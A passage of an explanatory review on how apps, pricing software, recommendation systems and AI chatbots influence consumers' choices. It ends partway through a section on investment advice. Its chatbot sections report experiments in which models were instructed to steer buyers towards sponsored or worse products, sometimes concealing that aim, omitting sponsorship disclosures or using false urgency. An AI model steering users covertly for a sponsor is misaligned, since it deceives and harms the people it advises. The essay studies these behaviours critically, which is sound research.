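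The Robinhood app displayed a "Top Mover" list of the 20 stocks whose prices had changed most that day, in either direction. Many other sites list gainers and losers separately and give gainers more prominence. Barber and colleagues found that Robinhood users bought both extreme gainers and extreme losers heavily, whereas other private investors preferred gainers. The list also left out companies worth less than $300 million. Users bought more of the stocks just above that limit than of stocks just below it with similar price changes. Companies worth $290 million and $310 million otherwise differ little, so this is good evidence that the list itself influenced what people bought.

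The list's cost to users is less clear. The researchers identified the stocks that gained the largest proportion of new Robinhood owners each day, about ten a day. Over the next 20 days these stocks returned 4.7 per cent less on average than standard benchmarks would predict, or 47 dollars less on a 1,000-dollar purchase. But users also found stocks through news and online forums, so the list does not account for all of that shortfall. Robinhood users as a whole did not reliably underperform the benchmarks. The Ontario commission also cites research at two German banks in which prominent lists of top movers did not affect returns. Those banks' customers were 45 years old on average and had nine years' investing experience.

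Moss (2022), in *How Do Brokerages’ Digital Engagement Practices Affect Retail Investor Information Processing*, studied the alerts that Robinhood automatically sent when a stock had risen or fallen by 5 per cent during the day. Trading by private investors rose by at least 25 per cent in the fifteen minutes after an alert, adjusted for how other investors reacted to the same price change. Only about 1 per cent of the Robinhood customers who owned the stock traded within an hour, so a small minority accounted for the increase.

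These customers' additional trades mostly went against the price movement. Sales made up 75 per cent of the increase in trades after a price rise, and purchases made up 83 per cent of the increase after a fall. Moss found no meaningful change in how well private investors' trades predicted later returns. An alert can also spare people from checking prices all day, which may benefit them even if it makes them trade more.

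### What play-money trials can show

The experiments are better evidence of cause than most studies of real accounts because they assigned participants to features at random. In an earlier FCA survey of 3,000 app users, those whose apps had more of these features traded more often and were more likely to show signs of problem gambling, but keen traders may have chosen apps with more of these features.

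The sizes of the effects are much less certain to carry over. The Ontario commission acknowledges that people may take more risks with play money than with their savings. The FCA used real money, but 50p is not enough to make most people careful. Both experiments lasted a single session, so participants had no chance to get bored of the points, regret a loss or switch off the notifications. They also tested features one at a time, while an app can combine several. The real-account studies also have gaps, since some of the trades Moss observed might have happened later that day anyway.

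### The case for engaging apps

Defenders argue that regulators should also consider the people who would not invest without such apps. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Schulp (2021) says in *Public Comment re* that digital access has opened markets to more investors and a wider range of them. Four trading apps reported 1.15 million new UK accounts in the first four months of 2021, nearly twice as many as all other platforms for private investors combined.

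That is a strong argument for cheap, simple accounts but a weaker defence of prize draws and constant notifications, because an app could drop these and still charge no commission. Gathergood and colleagues did not test whether such features persuade people to open an account.

Free access to trading may be hard to separate commercially from gamified features. *Investment Games* argues that gamification results almost inevitably from several market conditions, including competition between brokers over commissions. A broker that charges no commission can still profit when customers trade more, so the features may help pay for the free access. In that case, the customers who respond most to the prompts would be subsidising those who ignore them, and the FCA's results suggest that the first group may include more people with low financial literacy.

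### Acting on a message that carries no information

A message can change what people do by giving them a reason. The Ontario commission describes a US investing app that shows customers the estimated tax on a change to their investments before they confirm it. According to the company, customers who saw a tax of five dollars or more were 62 per cent less likely to go ahead. A customer who backs out because of the tax has a good reason and can explain it.

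The FCA's notifications offered no such reason. Prices were unpredictable, so participants who read that Company F had recent gains learned nothing about what its price would do next. Unlike the false stock warning, however, the message was not a lie, and participants could respond to it without believing anything untrue about the company.

Some people probably responded to the alerts because of a mistaken theory. Gathergood and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with similarly useless alerts, in which some participants ignored them while others traded as if prices were bound to return to their average. The second group reasoned badly, but the reasoning was their own, and a choice can be a person's own even if they have no good reason for it.

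The case is harder if a participant had no view about Company F and traded only because the message appeared. People often act on prompts that tell them nothing new. A commuter who smells coffee and buys a cup still makes her own choice, because the smell reminded her of something she likes. The notification might likewise have reminded the participant of a wish to trade. The control group traded a good deal without any prompting, so many participants may simply have enjoyed trading. But if the participant only wanted to earn as much as possible, the trade worked against that aim, and the message prompted it without giving any reason to trade.

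The trial cannot distinguish between these possibilities. By the same calculation as for the sign-ups, about one in ten trades in the notification group would not have happened without the messages. Nobody can identify those trades, and the traders might have explained them in the same way as the rest. Gathergood and colleagues leave open whether users know about such effects and would be content with them if they did. An investor who learned that notifications had caused a tenth of her trades might not mind, or she might turn them off.

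## Personalised recommendations, prices and credit offers

In the experiments on notifications and points, everyone in a group saw the same feature. Personalisation makes effects harder to measure, because two shoppers can open the same app at the same time and see different products, prices and payment offers. Outsiders then struggle to tell which differences came from the shoppers' profiles.

A shop can use a profile to predict several things about someone looking for headphones:

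- What she will like: she often buys audiobooks and train tickets, so the app lists pairs with good noise cancellation first.
- What she will pay: she rarely sorts by price, so the app gives her no voucher, although other shoppers get one.
- When she is easiest to sway: she buys most often after eleven at night, so the message arrives then.

When a shop correctly predicts a customer's taste, both usually benefit. If it can also predict what she will pay, it can keep more of the value of the sale. And if it can predict when she will be easily persuaded, it can sell her something she would have turned down the next morning.

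### Following a bad recommendation

People sometimes trust a recommendation more than their own comparison of the products. Banker and Khetani (2019), in *Algorithm Overdependence*, asked 157 people to choose one of six portable chargers. Some were plainly inferior because they cost more or held less charge than an otherwise identical charger on the list. Most participants first answered questions about their habits, supposedly so that an algorithm could recommend chargers, but their answers had no effect on the recommendations. When the recommended chargers were inferior, 49 per cent of participants chose an inferior charger, compared with 9 per cent of those who saw no recommendations.

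In another of their experiments, some participants chose a pair of headphones before seeing any recommendation. Of those who were then recommended an inferior pair, 77 per cent had first picked the better pair, but only 60 per cent chose it in the end. They had already looked at all five pairs, so inattention alone does not explain the switch. Banker and Khetani think people defer when they believe the algorithm knows more than they do. In a later experiment, an article warning about online misinformation did not reduce the effect overall.

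These experiments tested trust in personalisation, since nothing was personalised. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) did personalise the rankings, using each participant's measured attitude to risk to build one ranking that served the participant and another that served a hypothetical platform. Participants did worse with the platform's ranking. On average they were willing to pay for the ranking that served them, but they offered only 15 cents more for each extra dollar it would have earned them. If shoppers value good rankings this imprecisely, competition between shops may do little to improve the rankings.

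Tianshu Sun and colleagues ran a field experiment with more than half a million customers of the Chinese platform Alibaba. When the homepage algorithm could not use customers' personal data, they clicked on and bought far fewer of the products it recommended. Personalisation therefore led customers to buy more of the recommended products, but the result does not show whether the additional purchases suited them.

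*How do recommendations help consumer search products* (2023) distinguishes two ways recommendations can raise sales. They can help people find products that are worth more to them, or simply lead people from page to page, so that they see more and buy more. Both increase a shop's revenue, but only the first clearly benefits the shopper.

### When better data helps or harms the buyer

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good or bad, and the user finds out which by using it. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning that their faults stay hidden for a while. The paper gives the example of mobile games with attractive graphics and easy early wins, and also mentions products with hidden or delayed costs.

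The user knows that some products are glossy but not which ones. At first the platform doesn't know either. Once it has data on similar users, it can tell which products will look better to this user than they are. In the model only bad products are glossy, so the platform also learns that these products are bad.

The platform charges exactly what the user expects the product to be worth, because a lower price would give away revenue and she would refuse a higher one. As long as she finds no faults, her belief *μ* that the product is good grows according to

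d*μ*/d*t* = *μ*(1 − *μ*)(1 − *λ*)*γ*

Here *λ* is the chance that a bad product is still glossy, and *γ* is the rate at which a bad product without gloss shows its faults. When *λ* is high, she learns little from a trouble-free month, so her belief that the product is good rises slowly.

This simplified example uses invented numbers, covers three months and ignores discounting. A good app is worth 10 euros a month to the user and a bad one nothing. Of every 100 apps, 50 are good, 25 are bad and glossy, and 25 are bad without gloss. A bad app without gloss has a one-in-two chance of revealing its faults each month. The platform has two apps to offer. It can tell from its data that one is glossy and the other is not, so the other has a two-in-three chance of being good. The user thinks each app has a one-in-two chance of being good.

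Suppose first that gloss lasts all three months and the platform offers the glossy app. The user pays 5 euros in the first month. By the end of that month, faults would have appeared in half of the bad apps without gloss, leaving 50 good apps among the remaining 87.5. She now thinks her app has a 57 per cent chance of being good, so she pays 5.71 euros in the second month. In the third month she pays 6.15 euros. The platform collects a total of 16.87 euros for a worthless app.

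It could instead start with the other app and switch if faults appeared. The table compares the two strategies and adds a case in which gloss disappears almost at once.

| How long gloss lasts | Expected revenue, glossy app first | Expected revenue, other app first | User's average result under the platform's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three months | €16.87 | €16.58 | Loses €16.87 |
| Almost no time | €16.86 | €18.36 | Gains €1.64 |

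When gloss lasts, the platform earns 29 cents more by starting with the glossy app. This leaves the user about 20 euros worse off than if the platform had started with the other app, which would have gained her 3.42 euros on average. When gloss fades quickly, the glossy app soon disappoints her and stops earning money, so the platform earns more by guiding her to the other one.

Without data, the platform would have to guess which of these two apps to offer first. The user would then lose 6.72 euros on average if gloss lasted and 3.44 euros if it faded at once. Data therefore makes her worse off in the first case and better off in the second. (She loses money without data only because the example is limited to pairs that include a glossy app. Across all pairs she would break even.)

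Acemoglu and colleagues prove the general result that the data raises both the platform's profit and the average user's welfare if gloss fades fast enough, but raises profit and lowers welfare if gloss lasts long enough. They also show that a wider range of products can make this harm worse. If a quarter of all products are glossy, the chance of finding at least one glossy product is 44 per cent among two products and 94 per cent among ten.

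The harm depends on users never suspecting why they got a particular offer. According to the paper, if users treated every unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not exploit what it knew. Real shoppers probably suspect manipulation some of the time. The model shows how harm can arise, but it contains no sales data and doesn't estimate how often this happens.

The user in this model reasons well from what she knows. The platform misleads her by choosing which product she learns from. It doesn't bypass her judgement or give her a new desire, and it never has to make a false statement.

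### Individual prices

When a taxi fare rises with demand at midnight on New Year's Eve, everyone who asks for the same ride at the same moment should see the same fare. With individual pricing, two people can see different fares because the seller knows different things about them. Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining surveillance pricing and other data driven pricing practices* (2026) defines "surveillance pricing" as using personal data to charge individuals or groups different prices for the same thing. Hamilton, Collins and Olsen (2026), in *When Pricing Gets Personal*, include individual promotions in their definition. By that definition, a shop prices individually if it shows everyone the same price label but sends a 40-euro voucher only to the shoppers who seem likely to leave.

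Individual pricing is hard to recognise from outside. In 2023 the Belgian newspaper *La Dernière Heure* found that a ride from its Brussels office cost 17.56 euros on a phone with 12 per cent battery and 16.60 euros on a phone with 84 per cent. Uber denied using battery levels and said that fares depended on supply and demand, according to Al Jazeera's *‘Surveillance pricing’* (2025). One pair of fares cannot show whether battery level affected the price, because many other things could have caused the 96-cent difference.

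According to the FTC's 2025 staff findings, several companies that sell pricing tools credited them with raising clients' revenue by 2 to 5 per cent, and several claimed that margins rose by 1 to 4 per cent. In one of the staff's examples, a pharmacy sends discount codes to people who buy less often but not to its regular customers, because they will probably buy anyway, so the regular customers pay more.

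The revenue figures are the sellers' own, and some of the companies objected that their tools did not set individual prices and were not meant to. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented from the early release, arguing that staff should first finish the study, especially its work on how the tools affect prices. He now chairs the FTC, which in October 2026 ordered nine companies, including Uber, Delta, Walmart and Instacart, to explain how they use personal data to set prices (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*).

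The best recent test of prices that shoppers saw concerns the grocery-delivery company Instacart. *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), published by the think tank Groundwork Collaborative, describes how it and two partner organisations had volunteers put the same groceries in their online carts at the same time. Of the 437 people who sent in prices, 193 supplied records complete enough to analyse. Across the five stores tested, 74 per cent of the items had more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest. A dozen eggs at one Safeway store in Washington had five prices, ranging from $3.99 to $4.79.

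However, the researchers found no sign that these prices were personalised. Age, race, gender, income and past use of Instacart did not explain who saw which price. Instacart said it assigned prices at random to help retailers learn how customers respond. It told retailers on its website that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". The company ended the tests in December 2025, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025).

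Groundwork Collaborative estimates that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. The estimate is 7 per cent, the average variation in basket totals, of a year's spending of $17,424, so it fits a household that consistently gets the higher prices. A household that got high prices one week and low prices the next would lose much less.

Some shoppers also saw different discounts on the same final price. A bottle of ketchup cost everyone $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59. A shopper who bought it because of the larger discount paid the same as everyone else, but she was responding to an "original" price that some other shoppers didn't see.

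A personalised price can mislead in a similar way if shoppers don't know it is personalised. In August 2026 the FTC argued in a proposed policy statement that consumers expect a price to apply to everyone, according to CBS News' *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*. A shopper who thinks everyone is offered the same 240-euro price may see no reason to look elsewhere. Consumer Reports (2026) lists new state laws on personalised pricing in Maryland, Connecticut and New Jersey.

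### Whether individual prices help poorer buyers

The main argument for individual pricing is that it lets a shop lower the price for people who could not otherwise afford the product. Suppose the headphones cost the shop 100 euros. One shopper would pay up to 240 euros and a poorer one up to 150. With a single price, the shop earns 140 euros by charging 240 and selling one pair, or 100 euros by charging 150 and selling two. It charges 240, and the poorer shopper goes without. With individual prices it can sell to both.

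The result changes if the poorer shopper would pay up to 180 euros. The best single price is then 180 euros, which gives the shop a profit of 160 euros from two sales. With individual pricing, the poorer shopper gains nothing and the other pays 60 euros more.

Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested the argument with real buyers in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023). They used a randomised pricing experiment at the recruitment site ZipRecruiter to work out individual prices for its business customers. These prices raised expected profit by 19 per cent compared with the best single price. More than 60 per cent of customers would have benefited, but the rest would have lost more in total than those customers gained.

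These customers were businesses, so the study does not show what would happen to poor households. Willingness to pay is also an unreliable measure of wealth. The FTC's staff describe software that classifies a customer who chooses fast delivery for infant formula as a rushed parent who cares less about price. She might be rich, or she might have run out of formula and have no car. Individual pricing would help her only if the software could distinguish customers who can afford to pay more from those who have no alternative, and a profit-maximising shop has little reason to do that.

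### Finding the moment when someone is easiest to sway

The FTC staff also describe a visitor who stays on a betting site's homepage without placing a bet and then moves the cursor towards the button that closes the tab. The software treats this as hesitation and shows a pop-up of popular sporting events to keep the visitor there. In another example, a health company identifies customers whose area is flooding and advertises stress-relief supplements to them.

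The betting example is especially relevant to authenticity because the visitor seems to be having second thoughts, and the software uses signs of that hesitation to interrupt it. Someone who was only looking for a particular match might find the same pop-up helpful. As with the payday message, the software can work without distinguishing between these two kinds of visitor.

Both examples are hypothetical. The pricing firms' clients included online casinos and sports-betting companies, but the staff do not report that any client used the tools in this way. Ali Makhdoumi, one of the economists who developed the model of glossy products, is similarly cautious, saying in Duke's Fuqua School of Business' *How AI Could Potentially Manipulate Consumers* that platforms can predict the forces behind impulse buying and "may use them for gain".

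The live tests of notification timing at Kuaishou and Douyin come closest to a measurement, and their average effects were small. The effect on a few people could still have been large. If a message made one user in a thousand place a bet she had just decided against, the average would hardly change.

### Buy now, pay later

Sellers can personalise credit offers too. In the FTC's example, a car dealer's software labels a customer at a showroom kiosk as a first-time buyer, infers that she knows little about her options, and promotes particular loan rates to her. A loan can also be glossy in Acemoglu and colleagues' sense, because the borrower gets the goods immediately and any late fees come months later.

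Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana count buy now, pay later among the algorithmic tactics that lead people to overspend. But the main causal studies of such credit test only the effect of having access to it.

In *The Economics of "Buy Now, Pay Later"*, Tobias Berg and colleagues report a randomised experiment at a German online shop. Offering buy now, pay later credit raised sales by about 20 per cent, mainly among customers with low credit scores. By the estimate used earlier for dark patterns, about a sixth of sales with the offer would not have happened without it. Customers with low scores may have few other ways to borrow, so the credit may have let them buy things they needed, but they are also the most likely to miss a payment.

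Marco Di Maggio, Justin Katz and Emily Williams (2022) used US transaction records and differences in when retailers introduced buy now, pay later to study its effect on spending. Access to it increased people's total spending and the share that went to retailers. Total spending should not have risen this way if people had used the credit only to spread out payments for things they would have bought anyway. The researchers call this a "flypaper effect", because the extra money tends to stick where the credit is offered.

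The largest study of how buy now, pay later affects overdrafts and fees is *Buy Now Pay (Pain?) Later* (2024) by Ed deHaan and colleagues, who analysed bank and credit card records for 10.6 million US consumers. After people began using buy now, pay later, their overdraft charges, credit card interest and late fees rose compared with those of non-users. Some of these charges might have risen anyway, because people may turn to instalments when they are already running short of money. The researchers tried to rule this out, but bank records cannot do so as reliably as a randomised trial.

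Most users avoid the lenders' own late fees. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported in 2022 that 10.5 per cent of users at five large lenders had paid at least one such fee in the previous year. The average fee was about 7 dollars, on an average loan of 135 dollars.

For someone who pays on time, the credit can be cheaper than the alternatives. Suppose a shopper puts the 240-euro headphones on a credit card that charges 2 per cent a month, pays 60 euros at once and repays 60 euros of the price in each of the next three months. Interest-free instalments would save her the 7.20 euros of interest, although one late fee of 7 euros would cancel almost all of that saving. If she would not have bought the headphones without the instalment offer, the offer has increased her spending by 240 euros.

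None of these studies tested personalised offers, so they cannot show whether targeting particular customers adds to the effect of easy credit. A shop could test this by randomly dividing its customers into two groups and preselecting instalments for a tenth of each. It would choose that tenth at random in one group, and use software to choose the customers most likely to accept in the other. It would then compare borrowing and late fees among all customers in each group.

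## Chatbots that steer buyers towards sponsored products

A shopper who searches a shop's app for headphones gets a list that she can scroll through and sort by price, so she can see roughly what she gives up by choosing one pair. If she asks a chatbot which pair to buy for a noisy train, she may get a single paragraph that recommends one and explains why it would suit her. Software selects the products in both cases, but the chatbot's answer shows her less of what was left out, and any promotion is written in the same style as the facts.

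A chatbot can also answer a buyer's objections, unlike a ranked list or an ordinary advertisement. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) draws this contrast and gives a made-up example in which a customer asks for a leather bag. The chatbot suggests a slightly more expensive fabric one, asks whether the customer carries a laptop and offers a matching sleeve. When the customer declines the sleeve, the chatbot offers a discount for buying both. When the customer hesitates again, it mentions good reviews and a time limit, and the customer takes both.

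*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes several forms that promotion inside an answer can take. A sponsor might get the chatbot to name its headphones, dwell on their best feature, send the user to a particular shop, or gradually change the user's preferences over many chats. A platform can label a named product, but it has little to label if the answer only spends more words on noise cancellation than on price.

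### Which assistants carry advertising

ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published in October 2026, the ads are available in 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers have used them since the launch about eight months earlier. The number of advertisers was 20,000 in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

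Qiu and Mei compared what the main companies said about their assistants as of May 2026.

| Assistant | What the company said about advertising |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads can appear below answers on the free and Go plans, and do not influence the answers |
| Microsoft Copilot | Ads appear below the answer, with a line explaining their link to the conversation |
| Google AI Overviews | Ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within the overview |
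| Meta AI | Meta discloses no paid placement in chats but may use them to personalise ads on its other services |
| Perplexity | Users can buy products directly, but advertisers cannot pay to appear among them |
| Claude | No ads, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

None of these companies says it sells influence over the wording of an answer, but the conversation can still affect which ad appears. Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI's system uses a language model to interpret what a user wants across several messages and then runs an auction.

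OpenAI is also testing "Sponsored Agents", which users can chat with after clicking a business's ad (*Reimagining advertising with AI*, September 2026). A user who clicks the ad has some reason to expect a sales pitch. Most of the experiments below test a less open form of promotion, in which an assistant seems to be giving ordinary advice while following a commercial instruction.

### An experiment with 2,012 book buyers

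The most detailed test of this steering is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), which reports two experiments set in a realistic bookshop. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans and predictions in advance. They asked 2,012 US e-book readers to choose one title from a catalogue of 5,495, with an average price of $7.40. Participants expected to receive the book they chose.

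Software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, without telling most participants. The sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone choosing at random would pick one about 20 per cent of the time. Each participant shopped in one of five ways:

- Search placement: an ordinary search page put sponsored books first.
- Chat placement: a chatbot showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
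- Chat persuasion: the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- Labelled persuasion: the chatbot had the same aim, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw a "Sponsored" label on the promoted books.
- Concealed persuasion: the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people without letting them notice.

Each chatbot ran on one of five leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Qwen3 235b, Claude Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek v3.2. Afterwards, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the chatbot had favoured. Their detection score was the share of those named books that were sponsored. Participants who reported no bias scored zero.

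| Way of shopping | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a neutral chatbot did not significantly change the share of people who chose a sponsored book. When the chatbot argued for sponsored books, that share was 34 percentage points higher than with neutral chat. The results did not differ significantly between the five models.

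Salvi and colleagues also analysed the chatbots' tactics. In the chat-persuasion group, the chatbots praised nearly all the sponsored books and often tied them to the reader's own tastes. They gave warnings and reservations about the other books or described those books flatly, and wrote an average of 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. They rarely made outright false claims. Disparaging or neglecting the other books predicted success better than praising the sponsored ones did. However, the models chose their own tactics in each chat, so the readers who prompted more of these tactics may also have been easier to persuade.

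A reader in such a chat may hear nothing untrue and weigh what she is told sensibly. The seller influences her through what she learns, as with the glossy products in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. But in the chat the seller also gives her reasons, and some of them may be good.

### Whether the readers stood by their choices

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept it, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues reason that people would readily have given up books they did not want, and conclude that the chatbots created real conviction.

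This result doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In every group, most people preferred one dollar to a book that typically cost about seven, so few seem to have cared much about the book they chose. If readers were nearly indifferent between several novels, a persuasive chatbot could easily change which one they picked without changing how many took the dollar.

The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The fall was 3.2 points with neutral chat and a non-significant 1.2 points with search. Most people in the persuasion groups who had kept their book still wanted it after learning how they had come to choose it. Some of the rest may have been reacting to the explanation, which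 presented the experiment as a study of manipulation by AI. That would help explain why some people in the neutral chat group also gave up their books.

(The researchers later found that they could not deliver the e-books and paid people the retail price instead. They discovered this only after collecting the data, so it could not have affected the choices.)

### Labels and warnings

Salvi and colleagues predicted that labels would reduce the chatbot's influence. The share of people choosing a sponsored book was 5.7 percentage points lower with labels, but the difference was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, because the unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group in February, and the published margins of error are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. But even a 12-point fall would have left most of the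 chatbot's influence in place.

Even with the labels on screen, the average detection score was only 35 per cent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected a book's label with bias in the chatbot's advice. A reader who sees "Sponsored" next to one thriller may not realise that the doubts the chatbot raised about the other four also served the sponsor. The models sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

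Noticing the steering does not necessarily stop it from working either. Werner and colleagues told GPT-4, a much older model, to steer people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase without lying. About 61 per cent of participants noticed the steering. Among those who did not, the share choosing a given product was 45 percentage points higher when the chatbot favoured it than when it favoured the rival. Among those who noticed, the gap was still 30 points. Like Zaire, who knew why she was seeing advertisements for baby products, they could recognise the influence and still be affected by it.

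In another experiment with 179 people, Tang and co-authors tested personalised ads woven into chatbot answers. Qiu and Mei cite it among several studies suggesting that users often don't notice such ads and can find answers with ads at least as helpful as answers without them.

In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot told to hide its aim used less personalisation and described the other books more fully. The share of people it persuaded was 20 percentage points lower than for the chatbot without that instruction. Only 14.6 per cent of participants reported any bias. A firm that wanted to avoid complaints might accept being less persuasive.

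The result also complicates Susser and colleagues' view that manipulation is hidden influence. On their account, the concealed chatbot is the clearest case of manipulation among the five, yet the labelled one steered more people. How well an influence is hidden does not determine how much it changes people's choices, so a rule aimed only at secrecy would leave much of the effect in place.

### Steering towards a worse product

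The sponsored books were as good as the others on average. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to choose something clearly worse. The 233 participants faced either emotional dilemmas or purchasing decisions, which the researchers call financial decisions. The 116 people in the financial part considered a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and a clothing website.

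For each purchase, participants read about an imaginary shopper's needs and budget and rated four unbranded options. One fitted the shopper well. Another looked like a scam, available only by pre-order and with few or no reviews. A third did far more than the shopper needed and was over budget. The last was cheap at first but locked the shopper into fees that eventually exceeded the budget. Participants then chatted with an AI agent and rated the options again.

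All the agents ran on GPT-4o. The neutral agent's instructions were to help the user. The manipulative agent had a hidden target, a harmful option it was meant to promote. It earned 100 points if the user came to prefer that option, 50 if the user came to prefer another harmful option and none if the user came to prefer the best one. The strategy-equipped agent had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and changing the subject.

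| Financial decisions | Neutral agent | Manipulative agent | Strategy-equipped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Moved towards the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Stayed with the best option | 16.7% | 9.6% | 11.4% |
| Stayed with a harmful option | 23.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |

These figures come from the paper's detailed results, where each column adds up to 100 per cent. The abstract gives 62.3 per cent for harmful switches with the manipulative agent and 35.8 per cent with the neutral one, but these figures do not fit the other rows.

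The list of tactics made almost no difference to how many people switched. A firm would not need to know much psychology to get this effect, because the model found its own methods when given a hidden goal. The tactics may even have made the agent's attempts at influence easier to notice. In open comments, 29 per cent of participants suggested that the strategy-equipped agent was trying to influence them, compared with 13 per cent for the manipulative agent and none for the neutral one. The researchers had not asked about this directly, so others may have had suspicions they did not mention.

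Most people still found their agent helpful, including 86.8 per cent of those with the manipulative agent and 78.9 per cent of those with the strategy-equipped one, compared with 97.5 per cent of those with the neutral agent. Customer satisfaction is therefore a poor way to check whether advice serves the customer.

The effect would probably be smaller if the participants were spending their own money. They were choosing for an imaginary shopper and lost nothing by choosing badly. A "harmful switch" could also be a move from one bad option to another, which partly explains why the neutral agent's figure is as high as 28 per cent.

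### What the models recommend when a sponsor pays

Sabour and colleagues gave their agents an explicit reason to mislead people. A travel site would more likely just ask its chatbot to favour certain airlines. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, gave 23 models that kind of suggestion and tested them with simulated customers who asked for a flight. The model could recommend a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much.

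Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83 per cent for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50 per cent for GPT-5.1, 37 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro and 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64 per cent) than to those who seemed poor (49 per cent).

In a further test, Wu and colleagues specified the customer's wealth and the commission, and described each model's behaviour with a formula:

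log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = *α* − *β* × (extra price ÷ customer's wealth) + *γ* × commission

Higher log-odds mean a higher probability. *α* is the model's general tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, and *β* and *γ* are the weights it gives to the customer's cost and the company's earnings, respectively. An extra 300 dollars is a tenth of the wealth of someone with 3,000 dollars but a hundredth for someone with 30,000, so a model with a high *β* would recommend the sponsored flight to the poorer customer less often.

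Most models responded to the customer's wealth, but few responded consistently to the size of the commission. Some already recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could not raise the rate much. The request to favour a sponsor seems to have influenced these models more than the amount the sponsor paid.

Instructions could also protect customers, though not reliably. Most models recommended the sponsored flight less often when Wu and colleagues told them to consider only the customer's interests. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended it more often after nearly every added instruction, including that one. Newer models may behave differently, so a travel site would have to test the model it uses.

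Wu and colleagues also asked ten models to advise someone in serious financial trouble. The instructions encouraged the models to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high cost, when "doing so is necessary for the user's benefit". Nine of the ten recommended the lenders at least 60 per cent of the time, even though this condition gave every model a reason to leave the loans out. The tenth, Claude Opus 4.5, almost never recommended them.

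### When software does the buying

Some assistants can now make purchases as well as recommend them. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, the customer had already chosen an airline and asked the model to book it. Every model brought up a more expensive sponsored flight at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 Fast did so every time. The models did not misstate prices or flight times, but when they mentioned the sponsored flight, they failed to disclose the sponsorship about 65 per cent of the time on average.

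A shopping agent can also choose badly when no sponsor has instructed it. Qiu and Mei cite work by Allouah and colleagues, who found that agents' choices depended on a product's position on the page and whether the platform had endorsed it, and that sellers could gain sales by rewriting their product descriptions. The methods that shops use to influence people can therefore also influence software that buys on people's behalf.

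When a shopper delegates a purchase to an agent, the choice that would have to be authentic is her instruction rather than the selection of a product. If she tells the agent to buy the cheapest headphones with noise cancellation, she has chosen a rule, and anyone can check whether the purchase follows it. If she says "get me something nice", almost any pair could count as what she asked for, and the vaguer her request, the more a sponsor can influence which pair the agent buys.

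### Spending more without a sponsor

Even an ordinary chatbot may lead people to spend more. In the online magazine ProMarket, Zac and Gal describe an experiment in which 265 people each had 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they did not spend. One group used ordinary search. The others used ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or a version of ChatGPT that the researchers had told to steer people towards more expensive items.

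People using chatbots spent more than those using search, and the difference was largest with the altered chatbot, at more than a euro on average. In one chat about a black T-shirt under 15 euros, the altered chatbot suggested that the customer "invest just a bit more" in something that would last longer. Items chosen with a chatbot had no better customer ratings on Amazon, although star ratings are a crude measure of durability.

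Zac and Gal think the chatbots raised spending partly by recommending well-known brands, whereas Amazon's own search favours best-sellers. If that is right, the steering could have happened without anyone paying for it or even intending it. Chatbot users also trusted the advice less than search users trusted search, and found the task harder, so blind trust is not a good explanation for the higher spending.

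### Advice on investments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, is the closest test to a real financial decision. It asked 3,309 people in Britain, the United States and India to divide an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the British and American version, the steady fund could gain 8 per cent in a good year and lose 2 per cent in a bad one, while the risky fund could gain or lose 25 per cent or more.

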